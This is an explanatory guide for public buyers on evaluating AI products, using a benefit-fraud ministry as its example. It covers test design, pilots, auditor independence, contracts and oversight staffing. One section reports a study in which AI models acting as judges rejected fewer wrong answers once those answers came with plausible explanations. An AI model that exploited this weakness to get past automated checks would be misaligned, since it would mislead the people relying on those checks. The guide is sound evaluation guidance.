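The board has to choose a row before the test starts. If it plans for 59 cases but extends the test to 93 after seeing one failure, a system with a 5% failure rate gets a second chance to pass. This raises its probability of passing from about 5% to 7.5%, and further extensions would raise it more.

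### When cases are scarce or failures are rare

A small authority might have only 20 confirmed frauds on file. Even if the software catches all 20, it could still be missing up to 14% of frauds like them. The authority can pool its cases with neighbouring authorities if their forms and claimants are similar. Staff can also write artificial claims containing known tricks to see which ones the software misses, though this won't show how often real claimants use them.

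Rare failures need a different approach, because ruling them out with a random sample can take tens of thousands of claims. The ministry can learn more from fewer cases by testing mostly where it expects trouble, such as illegible forms or two tenants with the same name. Suppose the software fails on 10 of 100 difficult forms and 1 of 100 ordinary ones, and difficult forms make up 5% of the total. The estimated overall failure rate is then

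0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.45%

Some failures will be too rare for any affordable test to detect. The ministry can limit the damage from these by restricting what the software may do. For example, it could let a flag start an inquiry but never stop a payment.

### Compare it with the current method and a simple rule

Suppose the ministry takes 1,000 old claims that include 50 known frauds, and has each method flag 100. The clerks' current method catches 20 frauds and the software catches 27. A supplier would gladly present those two figures, but a rule that flags the 100 claims whose rent is furthest above the local average catches 24 and costs almost nothing. The software's lead of three frauds over that rule could easily be due to chance.

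Real products have done worse than a simple formula in this comparison. COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, and it can use 137 features of each person. Dressel and Farid (2018) found that its predictions were correct in about 65% of cases from a Florida county, while a formula that used only age and number of previous convictions was correct in about 67%.

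### Hide the supplier from the scorers

Some outputs, such as letters to claimants, need a person to judge them. An official can paste each supplier's letters into the same plain template, label them A, B and C, and mix in some that the ministry's own staff wrote. The scorers see the letters before any demonstration and don't learn who wrote them until they have handed in their scores.

An author's name can strongly sway expert reviewers. For *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Huber and colleagues asked more than 500 researchers to review the same finance paper, co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the little-known author's name. A known name may be fair evidence of quality when scorers can't examine the work, but these reviewers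 could read the whole paper.

Polish is harder to hide than a name, and hiding it would sometimes be a mistake. The ministry is paying partly for an interface that clerks find easy to use, so clerks should test that separately. Explanations are best left out of the scoring. Members who have to read them can first try to write their own explanation or record their own answer, which helped lay people in some experiments.

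### Why asking users is not enough

Even after the software passes a test on old claims, the ministry doesn't know whether using it helps clerks do their jobs. Asking the clerks is an unreliable way to find out, because people are poor judges of how much time AI saves.

The best-known evidence, now dated, comes from a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

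The true slowdown could have been from 2% to 39%, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying it to other kinds of work or later models. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the original developers' time by 18% and the new ones' by 4%, although neither result ruled out a small slowdown. METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason.

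In METR's later study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone had eight hours to speed up the same model-training program. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Everyone used AI, so the result shows how much more the newer model helped than the older one, but not how much either helped compared with working without AI.

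Developers today may therefore be right that AI speeds them up, but their estimates of the speedup still need checking. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on AI coding assistants, found that results were more positive for perceived productivity than for objective measures.

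Lay people make the same mistake on simple tasks, and using AI doesn't correct it. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 people on tasks such as adding two numbers. People expected a chatbot to save them 56 seconds per task on average, but it saved about 7 seconds, a saving that could have been due to chance. They were good at estimating how long they would take alone, but bad at estimating their time with AI. Those who had just used AI misjudged its savings more than those who had not.

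### Run a pilot that measures the finished work

The ministry can avoid this problem by randomly assigning each new claim to a clerk with the software or to one without it, and timing each claim until it is closed. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code, but their output of new software did not rise as much.

Time saved on a claim may also come back later as a mistake. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls the price at which such mistakes cancel out the savings the breakeven defect cost. Suppose the software saves ten minutes per claim but lets through one extra error in every 50 claims. Then

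breakeven defect cost = 10 minutes / 0.02 = 500 minutes

If correcting an error, including handling the claimant's appeal, takes more than about eight hours of staff time, the software wastes time overall. A pilot that measured only the time until the clerk pressed "submit" would have made the software look like a success.

The pilot also needs an exit, most simply a contract that ends on a fixed date unless the results meet the pass mark and the board votes to continue. Some of the schools that bought Evolv's scanners found out about the problems with years of payments left. A free trial needs an end date too, because staff come to depend on the product before anyone has negotiated its price. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, makes a similar point about the "free" security upgrades that Microsoft offered US agencies, and compares them with the discounts AI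 companies now offer.

### Who looks for failures, and who pays them

Someone who gains nothing from the sale should try to make the software fail. The clerks' union or a rival supplier would look hard for faults, but would also have reason to exaggerate them. A university group or another agency's technical staff might be better, if the ministry pays them and lets them publish what they find.

Making auditors more independent of the companies they audit can make their reports more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked a sample of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely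 that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. Because these changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone.

Technology buyers often rely on audits like Gujarat's earlier ones, in which the audited company pays the auditor. Dudley reports that cloud computing companies pay the "independent" assessors that the US government uses to verify the companies' security claims.

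Refusing payment doesn't remove the problem, because the company still controls access. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 without payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared much more internal information but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold details that could help other AI developers. Readers therefore can't check the reasoning, but METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. It could also publish its main conclusions about risk freely.

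Illinois passed a law in July 2026, SB 315, that requires large developers of the most capable AI models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Gujarat experiment suggests that how well these audits work will depend heavily on who chooses the auditors and whether anyone rechecks their work. The audits also examine the developer, so a ministry wouldn't learn from them whether a product built on the developer's model can spot benefit fraud.

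### Record predictions and check them

Each board member privately writes down the chance that the software will meet the pass mark, both before and after the demo. Once the result is known, the board can calculate a Brier score for each forecast, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. If a member went from 40% to 80% after the demo and the software then failed, the score worsened from 0.16 to 0.64. Over a few dozen purchases, the board could compare the average scores from before and after the demos to see whether demos make its forecasts better or worse.

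American weather forecasters have recorded their predictions this way for decades and are well calibrated. But they find out every day whether they were right, while a ministry might buy one AI system a year. Several ministries would have to pool their records to learn anything quickly.

### What contracts and procurement rules add

US federal guidance already recommends part of this procedure. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to test AI products before buying them "where practicable", a qualifier that makes it easiest for agencies in a hurry to skip testing. A companion memorandum required testing before agencies used "high-impact" AI, though senior officials could waive the requirement.

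In June 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the US government, proposed a standard AI clause that would hold contractors responsible for the models they supply. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes more than 75 responses. Nvidia argued that the clause would shut out openly available models, because their publishers have no contract with the government and can't take on the clause's obligations. Palantir objected to answering for other companies' models and asked GSA to withdraw the clause. A coalition of contractors wrote that they "can only be responsible for matters within their control".

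These companies have an interest in lighter duties, but the objection is fair for some requirements. A supplier that builds on another firm's model can't guarantee the model's political neutrality or reveal each step of its working. But it can test the finished product on the ministry's claims and switch models if the results are bad, so meeting a pass mark set in the contract is within its control. Shutting out open models would also make testing harder, because a buyer can run those on its own computers as often as it likes.

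Most existing contracts contain few safeguards of this kind. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate, while 5.3% addressed transparency and 2.4% addressed fairness and accountability. Some of the contracts run for a decade or more. Sharing contracts between governments saves work but can spread weak terms to many buyers.

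The Federation proposes standard clauses, closer review for riskier purchases, and compulsory fact sheets from suppliers. Closer review fits the evidence best, since it would put scarce testing time where a mistake does the most harm. Fact sheets are a weaker safeguard because suppliers often leave out performance results, and the coalition that collects the sheets mainly checks them for completeness, not accuracy. Kuehnert and colleagues want agencies to supplement the fact sheets with hands-on tests or outside evaluation.

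### Too few people to do the checking

These safeguards need staff, whom organisations may not have. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office responsible for the safe and lawful use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The department reported 378 uses of AI that month. The military services do much of the oversight themselves, but the body that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds that the office was unlikely to fill its vacancies during a reorganisation.

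The office also has a stake in the results of its checks. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the office's task was to speed up the adoption of AI by building trust through testing and monitoring. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* recommends giving the coordinating body clear duties and dealing with the staff shortage, and the Pentagon agreed to both. Even with these changes, the office may find it awkward to report that a system doesn't work, because its success depends on adoption.

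### AI judges fall for explanations too

A short-staffed buyer might have an AI model do the scoring. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models as judges of answers to questions about charts, medical scans and other images. On average, the judges rejected 42% of the wrong answers when they saw only the answers, and 30% when each answer came with an ordinary, plausible explanation. Explanations designed to persuade had about the same effect.

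The judges also rejected right answers less often, 13% of the time instead of 23%. Their overall accuracy therefore dropped by less than two percentage points, and a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. Lay people in the experiments on chatbot explanations similarly became more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong.

Explanations affected the smaller open models most, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Telling an AI judge to be conservative, or to answer the question itself first, helped on average. But the conservative instruction raised one model's rejection of wrong answers by 23 percentage points and slightly lowered another's. A ministry that wants to use an AI judge should remove the explanations before scoring, then include some answers it knows to be wrong and count how many the judge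 rejects.

### Penalties for false claims

The threat of a fine might keep suppliers honest without any work by the buyer. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 without admitting the allegations. Pieces Technologies paid nothing when it settled allegations about its hallucination rate, while the founder of Nate faces criminal charges.

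Suppose a false claim would earn a company $2 million in profit and has a 5% chance of being caught. A company that cares only about money will make the claim unless the fine exceeds $40 million. Bad publicity and the threat of prison also deter companies, but nobody seems to have measured how much enforcement cases have changed what other suppliers say. Penalties for false claims also don't apply to a presenter who shows six real successes and leaves out the failures.

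### What waiting costs

Testing delays good systems as well as bad ones. *AI adoption myth-busting*, the Open Contracting Partnership's guide for procurement officials, describes it as a myth that AI is always cost-effective, and also that it is never safe or cost-effective enough to use.

Suppose adequate fraud software would save the ministry £100,000 a month and inadequate software would do £400,000 worth of harm a month. A test takes three months. If the board is 40% confident in the software, using it during those months has an expected value of

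3 × (0.4 × £100,000 − 0.6 × £400,000) = −£600,000

so the board should wait. If it is 90% confident, the same sum gives +£150,000, which is what waiting would cost. It should then start using the software and test it at the same time. The two options break even at 80%, the same as the board's threshold for approval.

This calculation assumes that the board can stop whenever the results are bad and that money can make up for the harm. An innocent family that loses its rent money for three months might not think that money can make up for it. Where neither assumption holds, the board should test first even if it is quite confident.

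Models also change so quickly that a year-long evaluation may describe a product that is no longer sold. The ministry can reduce this problem by keeping its test claims secret and reusing them. Preparing the claims might take months, but testing the next version on them may take only a day. For a cheap subscription that a manager can cancel, an afternoon of testing on ten real tasks may be all that is worth doing.

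Few of these safeguards have evidence from people who buy or regulate AI, as the last column shows.

| Safeguard | What it counters | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing criteria and pass mark first | Changing the standard to suit a favourite | Lay people, in hiring experiments |
| Testing on the buyer's own unseen cases | Hand-picked demos and familiar benchmark tasks | Nobody, as an aid to boards; models' scores do change |
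| Comparing with the current method and a simple rule | Impressive figures with nothing to compare them with | Lay people, who choose better questions when they see both figures |
| Hiding the supplier's name | Reputation | Professionals (academic reviewers) |
| Removing explanations before scoring | Fluent reasons for wrong answers | Lay people and some professionals, with mixed results; AI judges |
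| Writing one's own explanation | Jargon that covers a gap | Lay people |
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Overreliance | Lay people; it can increase underreliance |
| Hedged wording | Unwarranted confidence | Lay people, with mixed results |
| Timing work in a randomised pilot | Users' mistaken impressions of time saved | Professionals (software developers) |
| A contract that ends unless the pilot passes | Paying for years for a bad purchase | Nobody |
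| Auditors whom the audited company doesn't choose or pay | Conflicts of interest | Professionals (pollution auditors) |
| Recording and scoring predictions | Overconfidence and convenient memories | Professionals (weather forecasters), without a comparison group |
| Supplier fact sheets | Missing information | Professionals, in interviews; many suppliers left out results |
| Fines for false AI claims | Lies, but not selective truths | Nobody |
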